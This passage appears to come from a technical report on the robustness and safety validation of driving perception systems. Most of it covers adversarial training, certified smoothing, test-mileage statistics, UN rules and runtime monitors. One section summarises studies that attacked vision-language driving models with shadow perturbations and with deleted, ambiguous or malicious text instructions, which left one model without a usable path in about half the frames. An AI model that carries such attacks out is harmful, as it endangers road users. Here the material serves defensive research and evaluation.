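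Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on images with corruptions unlike those in training, as Ford and colleagues found for fog and low contrast. The limit $e$ describes small changes spread over the whole image, whereas a sticker makes large changes in a small area. But the inner search works for any set of changes that software can explore. For a sign classifier, it could try different positions for a sticker, or different edges and levels of darkness for a shadow. The developer still has to decide in advance which changes to include.

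### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Testing with strong attacks only estimates robust accuracy, because a better attack might expose more errors. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the network gives the winning class for a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and no other class for more than a share $p_B$. The smoothed answer then can't change under any perturbation whose length, the square root of the summed squared changes, is below

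$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Since $p_B$ can be at most $1-p_A$, a simpler and safe value is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is the formula for the distance to a flat boundary given earlier. For a smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula becomes a guarantee.

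The 48 by 48 sign crop has 6,912 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is 0.58, which allows an attacker to change every input equally by fewer than two steps out of 255. With the same $p_A$, guaranteeing the prediction against changes of eight steps in every input would require a $\sigma$ of about 1.1. That is more than the whole range from black to white, and few networks or people could read a sign through that much noise.

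A sticker that covers 5% of the crop and changes each value there by 0.5 creates a perturbation of length 9.3, which is 16 times the radius within which the guarantee holds. Fog or a small shift of the sign can also easily exceed this radius. Within it, however, the guarantee covers every perturbation, including ones that nobody thought of during training.

Clean accuracy falls as $\sigma$ grows, because the noise hides detail such as the digits on a distant sign. Developers can limit the loss by training the network on noisy images. The computation required is a bigger obstacle in a car. The system can only estimate $p_A$ from a sample, and to be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, it must classify 688 noisy copies of the image and get the same answer every time. At 30 frames a second, one sign would require more than 20,000 classifications a second. A developer could use smoothing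 offline to compare networks, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to a network that classifies each image once.

### Giving rare classes more weight

None of these methods corrects an imbalance between common and rare classes. A developer can multiply the loss for each image by a weight that depends on its class,

$$\hat R_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i}\, J(\theta, x_i, y_i), \qquad w_k = \frac{N}{K\,n_k},$$

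where $K$ is the number of classes and $n_k$ the number of images in class $k$. With these weights, every class contributes equally to the total. Alternatively, the software can keep the ordinary loss but draw images from class $k$ with a probability proportional to $n_k^{\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ keeps the original frequencies, and $\gamma = 0$ makes all classes equally frequent.

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 images of people walking and 20 of wheelchair users. If training samples both classes equally often, each wheelchair image is used 500 times as often as each walking image. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is used about 22 times as often. Neither setting needs much extra computing, but the network can memorise 20 images repeated so often. In the two-Gaussian model, repeating an example doesn't reduce the noise in the weights, because $n$ counts different examples. Rebalancing therefore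 can't replace new recordings, and it gives no particular protection against perturbations.

Rebalancing also makes the network report too many wheelchair users in doubtful cases, because it trains as if half of all people used wheelchairs. In the example, rebalancing multiplies well-calibrated odds in favour of "wheelchair user" by 500, which adds $\ln 500$, or about 6.2, to the difference between the two scores. The developer can subtract this amount after training, or subtract less if missing a wheelchair user is worse than a false report. Accuracy on common classes may also fall, so average accuracy over all images can fall even when the rare class improves.

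### How robust accuracy grows with scale

The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255, rose from 47% in 2018 to 71% in 2023. In 2024, the best model by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7%. The top entry in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison has a robust accuracy of 75.3% and an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images. That comparison includes no CIFAR-10 models from after 2024, so it may omit newer methods.

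Much of the progress came from larger networks and generated images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million different generated ones, with some real ones mixed in. Another model that trained only on generated images still reached 71.7%. The researchers fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

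where $N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $D$ the number of training images. Both $B'$ and the floor $E'$ fall as the generated images become more like real ones. For one of the better image generators, the estimated floor was 0.56, compared with 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. More images from the same generator could never close that gap.

According to the fitted curves, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate when the images are good. Earlier developers trained networks that were too large on too little data. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder beat it by about one point. The fitted law also predicts that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training computation to perform as well. This is useful in cars because a smaller network saves time and power on every frame.

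More computing power is unlikely to solve the problem. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

Some of the remaining errors come from the test images. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. If people got all the others right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%. The researchers used these answers and GPT-4's to judge that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some now appeared to show a different one. Without those 727, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%. Three colleagues are a small panel, but the result is a good reason to have people check attacked signs before counting every wrong answer as an error.

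Robustness also suffers when the same amount of data has to cover more classes. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, but spreads them over 100 classes. According to *Robust Alignment* (2026), a small network trained with one adversarial method reached 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 54.1% and 25.2% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy fell by a third and robust accuracy by half. CIFAR-100's classes are also harder to tell apart, so having fewer examples per class explains only part of the drop.

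### What carries over to driving

The gap between clean and robust accuracy also appears for house numbers, ImageNet photographs and traffic signs, so developers should expect it in driving networks too. But they can't apply Bartoldson and colleagues' figures to driving, because that study tested one family of networks on one set of small images. The researchers ask for tests on other datasets and models.

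A camera frame has about 1,360 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, and adversarial training recalculates the perturbation ten times for each frame. For a detector, the attack also has to try to remove boxes, add false ones and move correct ones. A developer could therefore start with the sign classifier, whose crops have about twice as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image.

Generated data are also harder to use for driving than for CIFAR-10. A generator can learn from 5,000 real training images of each CIFAR-10 class, and each image it produces needs only one label. A driving scene needs a correct box for every object, and a rare class may have only a few dozen real examples. The success of generated images on CIFAR-10 is therefore good evidence that they can help with classes that have many real examples, but weak evidence that they can help with rare cases such as wheelchair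 users at dusk.

### Vision-language models under attack

Large pretrained models might avoid the data shortage because they have already trained on a wide range of images. The worldwide sign tests by Zhao and colleagues offer some support for this, since CLIP lost much less accuracy in rare categories than an ordinary network did. MohajerAnsari and colleagues fine-tuned six vision-language models, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and NVILA, and tested them on the same shadow attack as the ordinary classifiers.

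Without adversarial training, these models lost between 8.6 and 15.8 points on German signs, with an average of 12.7, while the two ordinary classifiers lost 39 and 73. The models lost less in two other tests, averaging 7.8 points against a painted road patch meant to disturb steering and 5.4 against camouflage meant to hide cars. Adversarial training changed the accuracy of the two models the researchers tried it on by no more than three points.

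These results don't show how the models would cope with an attack designed for them. All three attacks came from earlier work on conventional networks, and the researchers don't report tailoring any of them to the vision-language models. Ma and colleagues' tests showed that an altered sign that fools one detector nearly every time may rarely fool another. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP matches noise-like images to almost any phrase, which is a reason to expect that tailored attacks would work. The study of the vision-language models also reports NVILA's accuracy on attacked signs inconsistently, as 98% in one place and 86% in another.

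Pretraining didn't remove the need for labelled driving data either. Before fine-tuning, the six models classified between 1% and 31% of the signs correctly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be more accurate before fine-tuning.

### Vision-language models under corruption

For whole driving systems, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, simulated darkness, excessive brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur on scenes from nuScenes. They measured how often the planned path would have hit something. The last column averages their published rates over the six corruptions:

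| System | Uses a language model | Collision rate, clean images | Collision rate, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| VAD | No | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | Yes | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | Yes | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Collision rates rose much less in the systems with a language model. However, one of these, OpenEMMA, had more collisions on clean images than most of the other systems had on corrupted ones, so its smaller increase is not a reason to prefer it. The camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM is better evidence for using a language model, since it used the same kind of sensor as UniAD and had fewer than half as many collisions under corruption.

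The comparison has weaknesses. Liao and colleagues designed RoboDriveVLM and had to rebuild DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published descriptions. The test wasn't closed-loop. Collisions were also so rare that a rate of 0.13% is about seven of the 5,689 frames per corruption, and neighbouring frames aren't independent. Another measure was less favourable to RoboDriveVLM. Corruption increased the camera-only version's average distance from the recorded path by about 31%, compared with only 19% for VAD, although RoboDriveVLM stayed closer to the path.

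Language models also add a new way to fail, because they take instructions as text. When Liao and colleagues deleted words from these instructions, the collision rate of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM rose from 0.18% to 1.10%, more than under any sensor corruption. When they added ambiguous remarks about the drive, as if from people in the car misreading a map or confused by a traffic sign, OpenEMMA failed to produce a usable path in 2,919 of 5,689 frames. UniAD and VAD can't fail in this way because they take no text instructions.

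Malicious text made the full RoboDriveVLM fail to produce a usable path in 2,916 frames, about half the test. Yet its collision rate appeared to improve, from 0.14% to 0.10%, because the calculation leaves out those frames. Liao and colleagues add a penalty for them, but it multiplies the score by only about 1.5 when half the outputs are missing. Testers should report unusable outputs separately and check what the car does when it receives one.

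Adapting the model to the corrupted data before the test reduced the number of failures from 2,916 to 32. The model produces one path from the cameras, one from lidar and one from all the sensors, then trains on whichever it rates most probable. This method needs no labels, but the model trained on 32 samples taken from the test, and a car that meets an unexpected disturbance would not have such samples beforehand.

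Speed is another obstacle. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for perception. On a data-centre graphics processor, LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 m in that time. NVILA took 80 milliseconds on this kind of hardware, but a car's computer has less processing power and memory. Storing LLaVA's parameters with fewer bits, a common way to shrink a model, slowed it in their test to 2.2 seconds with 8 bits and 11.7 seconds with 4.

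## Working out how much test data a safety claim needs

Someone has to decide how many error-free tests are enough to support a safety claim about a network. For one well-defined situation, a short calculation gives the number. It is harder to meet the calculation's assumptions and to allow for situations that nobody has defined.

### The limit after a test without errors

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with an unknown probability $p$ at each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. To find how large $p$ could be before a clean test became surprising, set this chance to 5%:

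$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a perception system makes no errors in $n$ independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above $3/n$, fewer than 5% of tests of this size would be error-free. The true rate may be far below the limit.

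For example, a developer might want to claim fewer than one miss per 100,000 encounters with a child who steps out from behind a parked car. Supporting that claim takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. If a car meets this situation once per 10,000 miles, the test takes 3 billion miles.

A detector that barely meets the claim would almost always fail this test. One with half the permitted miss rate would pass only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the detector has to miss no more than about one child in 2.8 million, which is 28 times better than the claim. Allowing a few misses gives a good detector a better chance, but makes the test longer:

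| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Miles needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 3.0 billion | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 4.7 billion | 31% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 6.3 billion | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050,000 | 10.5 billion | 57% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who extends the test after every miss and stops as soon as the result looks good enough has more than a 5% chance of accepting a detector that is too unreliable.

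### Why video frames aren't separate trials

A camera that records 30 frames a second and films each cyclist for ten seconds produces 300,000 images from 1,000 cyclists. But if the detector misses a cyclist because of an unusual trailer, it will probably miss that cyclist in most of the 300 frames. If it misses none of the 1,000 cyclists, the test supports an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the miss rate. Counting each image as a separate test would wrongly lower that limit by a factor of 300, to 1 in 100,000.

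A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent trials in $n$ encounters with $m$ frames each:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same encounter. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300,000 images are worth about 2,000 trials. Even with $\rho = 0.1$, they are worth fewer than 10,000. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for tests without errors.

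Whole encounters can also depend on one another. A hundred cyclists filmed on one street on one afternoon share the same light, background and lens. The German traffic sign benchmark's 12,630 test images show only about 421 individual signs, so a perfect score would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.7% per sign, not the 0.02% obtained by treating every image as independent.

Abrecht and colleagues consider it very difficult to draw even approximately independent samples from something as varied as driving. They add that independent sampling isn't always suitable. For example, a tester who wants to measure the effect of low sun has to select scenes with low sun. Such a test can reveal a weakness, but its error rate doesn't apply to driving in general.

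### Mileage in 2016 and today

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving a claim about road deaths would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive. They concluded that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone before they release a system.

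Driverless fleets have since covered much of that distance. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, the total would have passed 300 million by the end of September. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a lower rate of about two million miles a week, or 26 million a quarter, which may be out of date.

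Reaching 275 million miles isn't enough by itself to meet Kalra and Paddock's test. They assumed no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. They also assumed one unchanging system, whereas Waymo's total spans years of software changes. Waymo's miles come from five urban areas, while the American death rate includes deaths on country roads and long motorway drives. The mileage is much more informative about injury crashes, which are far more common than deaths. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

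In 271 million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered a child behind a parked car about 27,000 times. If they had missed none of them, the upper limit on the miss rate would be one in 9,000 encounters. Driving 3 billion miles at the present rate would take about another 14 years.

Miles with a human supervisor accumulate faster. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla is aiming for 10 billion supervised miles as a threshold for safe unsupervised driving. That distance would contain a million of the invented encounters, but they count as trials of the detector only if someone checks whether it detected the child. They are weaker evidence of how the whole car performs, because the supervising driver may have braked before the car's own response was clear.

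### Estimating what the data haven't shown

The rule of three applies only to situations that the tester has counted. A rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates how often new types will appear. If $N$ is the number of recorded situations and $N_1$ the number of types that occur exactly once among them, then

$$P(\text{next situation is of a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

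We can see why by leaving out each situation in turn and checking whether its type still occurs in the rest of the data. The type is missing only if it occurred once, so the share of situations that would have been new is exactly $N_1/N$. In an invented dataset of 50,000 situations with 400 types seen exactly once, the chance that the next situation is of a new type is about 400/50,000, or 0.8%. If the car records one situation every 20 miles, it meets a new type about every 2,500 miles.

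The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. The list of conflicts that Yildiz and colleagues use has 95 entries under 13 headings, such as "rear end" and "turn across path". Among the 50,000 situations, probably no heading would occur just once, so using headings as types would give an estimate of zero. Using the 95 entries instead, the estimate could never exceed 95/50,000, or 0.19%. Adding five kinds of weather and four of light makes 1,900 possible types, and many more might occur only once. If every difference in the image counts, every situation is its own type and the estimate is 100%.

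A useful definition of a situation type groups situations that the tester expects the system to handle equally well. The tester should fix the definition before counting, then repeat the calculation with a coarser and a finer one. The data also have to be a fair sample of driving, because a dataset selected for rare events would make new types look more common than they are.

### Surprises that continue after every fix

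A natural way to improve a system is to drive until it fails, fix the cause and drive on. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make a car safe enough. Whether it works depends on how the surprises are distributed. The table compares two invented worlds in which a car meets equally many surprises:

| | Few types | Many types |
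|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| All surprises together | One per 10,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Types seen in a million miles | All 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises left after perfect fixes | Almost none | One per 10,100 miles |

If there are many rare types of surprise, driving a million miles and perfectly fixing a hundred of them eliminates only 1% of surprises. Halving the surprises would take about 69 million miles and 5,000 fixes. Americans drive three trillion miles a year, according to Infobae, so a type that occurs once per 100 million miles happens 30,000 times a year across the country, even though a single fleet rarely encounters it.

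The Good–Turing rule helps a developer tell whether a car faces a few types of surprise or many. In either case, the car meets about 100 surprises in its first million miles. If there are few types, each occurs about ten times, but if there are many, nearly every type seen occurs only once, and the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is close to 100%. A log in which failures rarely repeat therefore suggests that many types remain unseen, even if the engineers have fixed every failure in it.

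The argument is weaker if one fix covers many types. For example, teaching a car to slow down for any unidentified object in its lane could handle sofas, ladders and fallen branches. But a developer has to show that the fix also works on surprises that didn't prompt it. Koopman concluded that a car has to recognise when it has met something unfamiliar and stay safe anyway.

### How test data lose their value

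A test set provides its strongest evidence the first time a developer uses it. Suppose the detector misses three children in 300,000 encounters, and engineers retrain it on those three cases and run the test again. Even if it misses none the second time, the result doesn't support a miss rate limit of one in 100,000, because the engineers have removed the errors that this test could find. They need to test the detector on new encounters to support that limit.

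Choosing among versions causes a similar problem even if nobody trains on the test data. Suppose 20 versions all have a miss rate exactly at the permitted limit, and each has a 5% chance of a clean test. If their results were independent, the probability that at least one passes by luck would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. On a shared test set the results are correlated, so the probability is lower, but it is still likely to exceed 5%. A team can reduce this risk by logging every use of the test set and keeping part of it sealed until the final version is tested.

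Near-duplicates of training scenes reduce the number of informative trials. If 30% of the 300,000 test encounters closely resemble training scenes, a network that has memorised those scenes will pass these encounters. The other 210,000 support a limit of only one in 70,000. Splitting the data by place and date, as well as by recording, removes many of these matches.

Wrong labels can hide the errors that the test is meant to count. If the checkers notice only a share $s$ of the real misses, a clean test supports a limit of

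$$p < \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

With $s = 0.8$, the developer needs 375,000 encounters instead of 300,000. The label audits described earlier suggest that $s$ is rarely 1. If the labelling software tends to miss the same children as the detector, $s$ may be close to zero for those children.

After a software change, old test results may no longer apply. A developer can run the new version of a detector on the stored encounters, provided nobody has used them for tuning. Miles driven by the whole car are harder to reuse, because the new version might have braked earlier or taken another path, and the recorded traffic can't react to that. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argues in comments to the US road safety agency NHTSA that developers need processes to keep safety claims valid as software updates and new operating areas change the system.

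### Ways to need less mileage

Developers can get by with fewer miles if they are willing to assume more:

| Method | How it saves miles | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Creates the encounter instead of waiting for it | The list is complete, its frequencies are right, and the tests match the road |
| Importance sampling in simulation | Runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur | The simulator is realistic, and no important failures lie in conditions it rarely runs |
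| Prior evidence | Counts earlier tests | The earlier results apply to this version and this ODD |

In a scenario test, the developer stages or simulates each type of situation and measures how often the system fails. The overall failure rate per situation is then

$$F = \sum_s f_s\,q_s + f_{\text{new}}\,q_{\text{new}},$$

where $f_s$ is the share of situations that are of type $s$ and $q_s$ the system's failure rate in them. The last term covers types that aren't on the list. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a developer who wants to measure risk should also multiply each term by the harm a failure would cause.

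Suppose the system never fails in any listed situation, and 0.8% of situations are of a new type, as in the Good–Turing illustration. The overall failure rate then stays within one per 100,000 situations only if $q_{\text{new}}$, the failure rate in situations of a new type, is at most one in 800. Tests of the listed types can't show whether the system meets this limit. The developer could leave some types out of development and use them to estimate $q_{\text{new}}$, if they resemble the types that nobody has thought of.

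Importance sampling saves simulation runs by concentrating on conditions where failures are likely. The software draws situations $x_i$ from a test distribution $g$ instead of the road distribution $h$, then corrects for the difference by weighting each failure:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\;\frac{h(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

For example, if a system fails only in dense fog, which affects one encounter in 1,000, and fails in 1% of those encounters, its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. In a simulation of 10,000 encounters, half of them in dense fog, it would fail about 50 times. Each failure is weighted by the real share of fog encounters divided by the simulated share, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002/10,000, again one in 100,000. Finding 50 failures by ordinary sampling would take about 5 million encounters.

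The saving depends on $h$ being right. If fog is three times as common as the developer thinks, the true failure rate is three times the estimate. If the system also fails in low sun, which the simulation rarely includes, the estimate may omit those failures entirely. More runs in fog don't correct either error or make up for unrealistic simulated fog.

Prior evidence can enter the calculation as a number of earlier clean encounters. If the developer treats it as equivalent to $b$ such encounters (in statistical terms, a Beta(1, $b$) prior), then after $n$ new ones without a miss the 95% limit is about

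$$p < \frac{3}{b+n}.$$

Earlier evidence worth 200,000 encounters reduces the new test from 300,000 encounters to 100,000. Unlike the earlier limit, this one means there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below it, but that probability depends on choosing $b$ well. A previous version's results deserve less weight if the new version has a different camera or will drive in another country. The developer should also report the limit with $b = 0$, so that an assessor can see how much of the claim comes from the new test.

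### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems that do all the driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that members voted on identical sets of rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this.

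The central document is a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, the evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and authorities may ask for more. Manufacturers also have to describe the ODD and show that their simulation tools are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers need audited safety management, a data recorder in the car and continuous monitoring after release.

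The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, later amendments to the text for the 1958 agreement mostly concern numbering and wording, along with fallback requirements and data recording. So the adopted rules probably don't specify a number of miles or clean encounters either.

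Consumer Reports objected that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also asked that companies report the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash counts alone can't support a safety assessment. It warned that a safety case could become a documentation exercise without independent checks.

Under the 1958 agreement, the rules are still a draft, UN Regulation No. 185. A treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News had reported in June that the process would take roughly a month, which doesn't match the notice.

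The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. The Beijing news site 千龙网 reports in *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) that China has drafted a mandatory national standard, which adds a uniform set of test scenarios and was awaiting approval in June.

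More detail on acceptable evidence should come from a guidance document. The forum plans to discuss it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Unless the document sets figures, each manufacturer will have to propose its own error limit and amount of test data, and the authority will have to decide whether they are adequate.

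## Detecting degraded and unfamiliar inputs while driving

However much a developer records and tests, a car will eventually meet something that neither the training data nor the tests covered. As Koopman concluded, the car then has to detect this and stay safe anyway. A monitor is software that checks a network's inputs, internal values or outputs while the car drives, and raises an alarm when the result may be wrong.

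A monitor has to detect both degraded and out-of-distribution inputs. In a degraded input, familiar things are hard to make out, for example because low sun washes out the image. An out-of-distribution input may be perfectly sharp, but it shows a kind of thing missing from the training data, such as an electric scooter when scooters were new.

### What the car can do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the car has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. The car can rely more on another sensor, slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

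Slowing down works well when the car can still detect objects reliably, but only at short range. It must then be able to stop within that range. Suppose fog cuts the range to 30 m on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and the car takes one second to react. By the stopping-distance formula from the stop sign simulations, it should drive no faster than about 35 km/h. If the range falls to 20 m, the limit is about 28 km/h.

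A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hit from behind, so the system needs enough working perception to reach the hard shoulder. Some driverless cars can ask remote staff for help, but the staff can make mistakes too.

A driver using driver assistance may not be watching the road. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* explains that drivers can become less vigilant when automation handles routine driving smoothly. Suppose a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take over. At 100 km/h the car travels 139 m in that time, so it should start slowing down before the driver responds.

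Conditions that impair a car's forward cameras make the driver's attention more important, but they can also make that attention harder to monitor. Tesla uses a cabin camera for this, but according to its owner's manual, the monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun affects the forward cameras and is also a common reason to wear sunglasses. Tesla claims that version 15 of its driver-assistance system makes the monitoring available more often with hats and sunglasses, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

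### Confidence thresholds and calibration

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's highest softmax value falls below a threshold. To choose a sensible threshold, a developer needs to know how confidence relates to accuracy. A network is calibrated if, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. The usual test sorts $N$ predictions into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

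$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ predictions with accuracy $a_b$ and mean confidence $c_b$. This is the expected calibration error. If a network reads 1,000 signs with a mean confidence of 0.95 and gets 880 right, that group has a gap of 0.07.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a number $T$ before the softmax step. The developer chooses the $T$ that best fits the validation data. In the earlier illustration, the network gave the 60 km/h sign a softmax value of 0.69. With $T = 2$, the value falls to 0.58. The network still gives the same answer, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 would now reject it.

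Calibration on clear images doesn't guarantee calibration in fog, nor does it make confidence meaningful for an object that belongs to none of the classes. Low confidence is a good reason for caution, but high confidence is weak evidence that the input is familiar, as the noise-like images made by Salvatore and colleagues show. A confidence threshold also can't flag a cyclist for whom the detector produced no box.

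### Disagreement and distance from the training data

Another monitor runs several networks, trained from different random starting values, and compares their answers. If network $m$ of $M$ gives the softmax values $p^{(m)}$, a standard measure of disagreement is

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

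The entropy $H$ is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Suppose two networks classify a sign half covered in snow, and both assign 50% to each of two speed limits. Their average is also split evenly, but the disagreement is zero because the image is ambiguous to both. If one network instead assigns 90% to the first limit and the other assigns 90% to the second, the average is the same, but the disagreement is 0.37. Networks often differ in this way on unfamiliar inputs because nothing in training made their predictions match there.

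Five networks need about five times the computation of one, and they may still all give the same wrong answer. If the training data labels every scooter rider as a pedestrian, all five networks will probably make that mistake.

A third method measures how far an input lies from the training data. It uses the network's own internal values $h(x)$, usually from a late layer, and compares them with the average values $\mu_k$ for each class:

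$$D(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ accounts for some values varying more than others and for some varying together. The developer can set the threshold at the distance that 1% of familiar validation images exceed, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 1% as long as conditions stay the same.

Measuring how far a network's internal values lie from those of its training data can catch an unfamiliar object that the network classifies confidently, but only if the object produces unusual values. The network learns to compute these values to separate its own classes, so if it has no class for scooter riders, it may discard whatever distinguishes them from pedestrians. Distance also doesn't measure danger, since a bus in an unusual colour may lie far from the training data and still be easy to avoid.

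### Checking the sensors directly

Software can check the quality of sensor data without recognising any objects. It can count overexposed pixels, measure sharpness, compare the number of lidar points from the road surface with the number expected, and test whether edges in the camera image line up with edges in the lidar data. Software can also use a map to check how far away the car recognises objects. If the car usually recognises mapped signs at 80 m but today recognises them only at 40 m, its effective range has probably halved.

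These checks are suited to detecting fog, dirt and broken sensors, but a sharp image of an unknown vehicle passes all of them. Degradation is also hard to judge from images. The network in Aher's tests estimated sensor health much better for some corruptions than for others. Developers should therefore test a monitor separately on each kind of degradation and on unfamiliar objects.

### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

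In road-anomaly segmentation, software scores each pixel for how unlikely it is to belong to a known class. Testers often set the score threshold so that the software catches 95% of anomalous pixels and misses 5%, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. This false-alarm rate is called FPR95.

Recent methods have low false-alarm rates on benchmarks with easily visible anomalies. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate of 2.89% on SMIYC-Anomaly, a set of photographs with varied and mostly conspicuous objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Static, which are street scenes with unusual objects pasted in. Because the two rates were measured on different images, they can't be used to rank the methods.

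Small objects on the road are harder to detect. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, the method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* reached an average precision of 69.5, up from 46.0 for the older method it builds on. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reached 75.0 with added text prompts for unfamiliar objects. Even without the prompts, its false-alarm rate was 24.5 percentage points lower than that of Maskomaly, an earlier method that also needs no extra training. Maskomaly must have flagged at least about a quarter of the ordinary pixels.

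These rates are calculated per pixel, but drivers care about objects. Suppose the test images contain a sofa of 9,600 pixels and a brick of 400. Software that finds the whole sofa but misses the brick catches 96% of the anomalous pixels. False alarms can also be more frequent than the 2.89% rate suggests. In a frame of 1360 by 1024 pixels, that rate means about 40,000 wrongly flagged pixels on average. If they form a patch on the road each time, the monitor raises a false alarm in every frame. The software therefore has to group the flagged pixels and decide which groups matter.

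### About 100 false alarms for every true one

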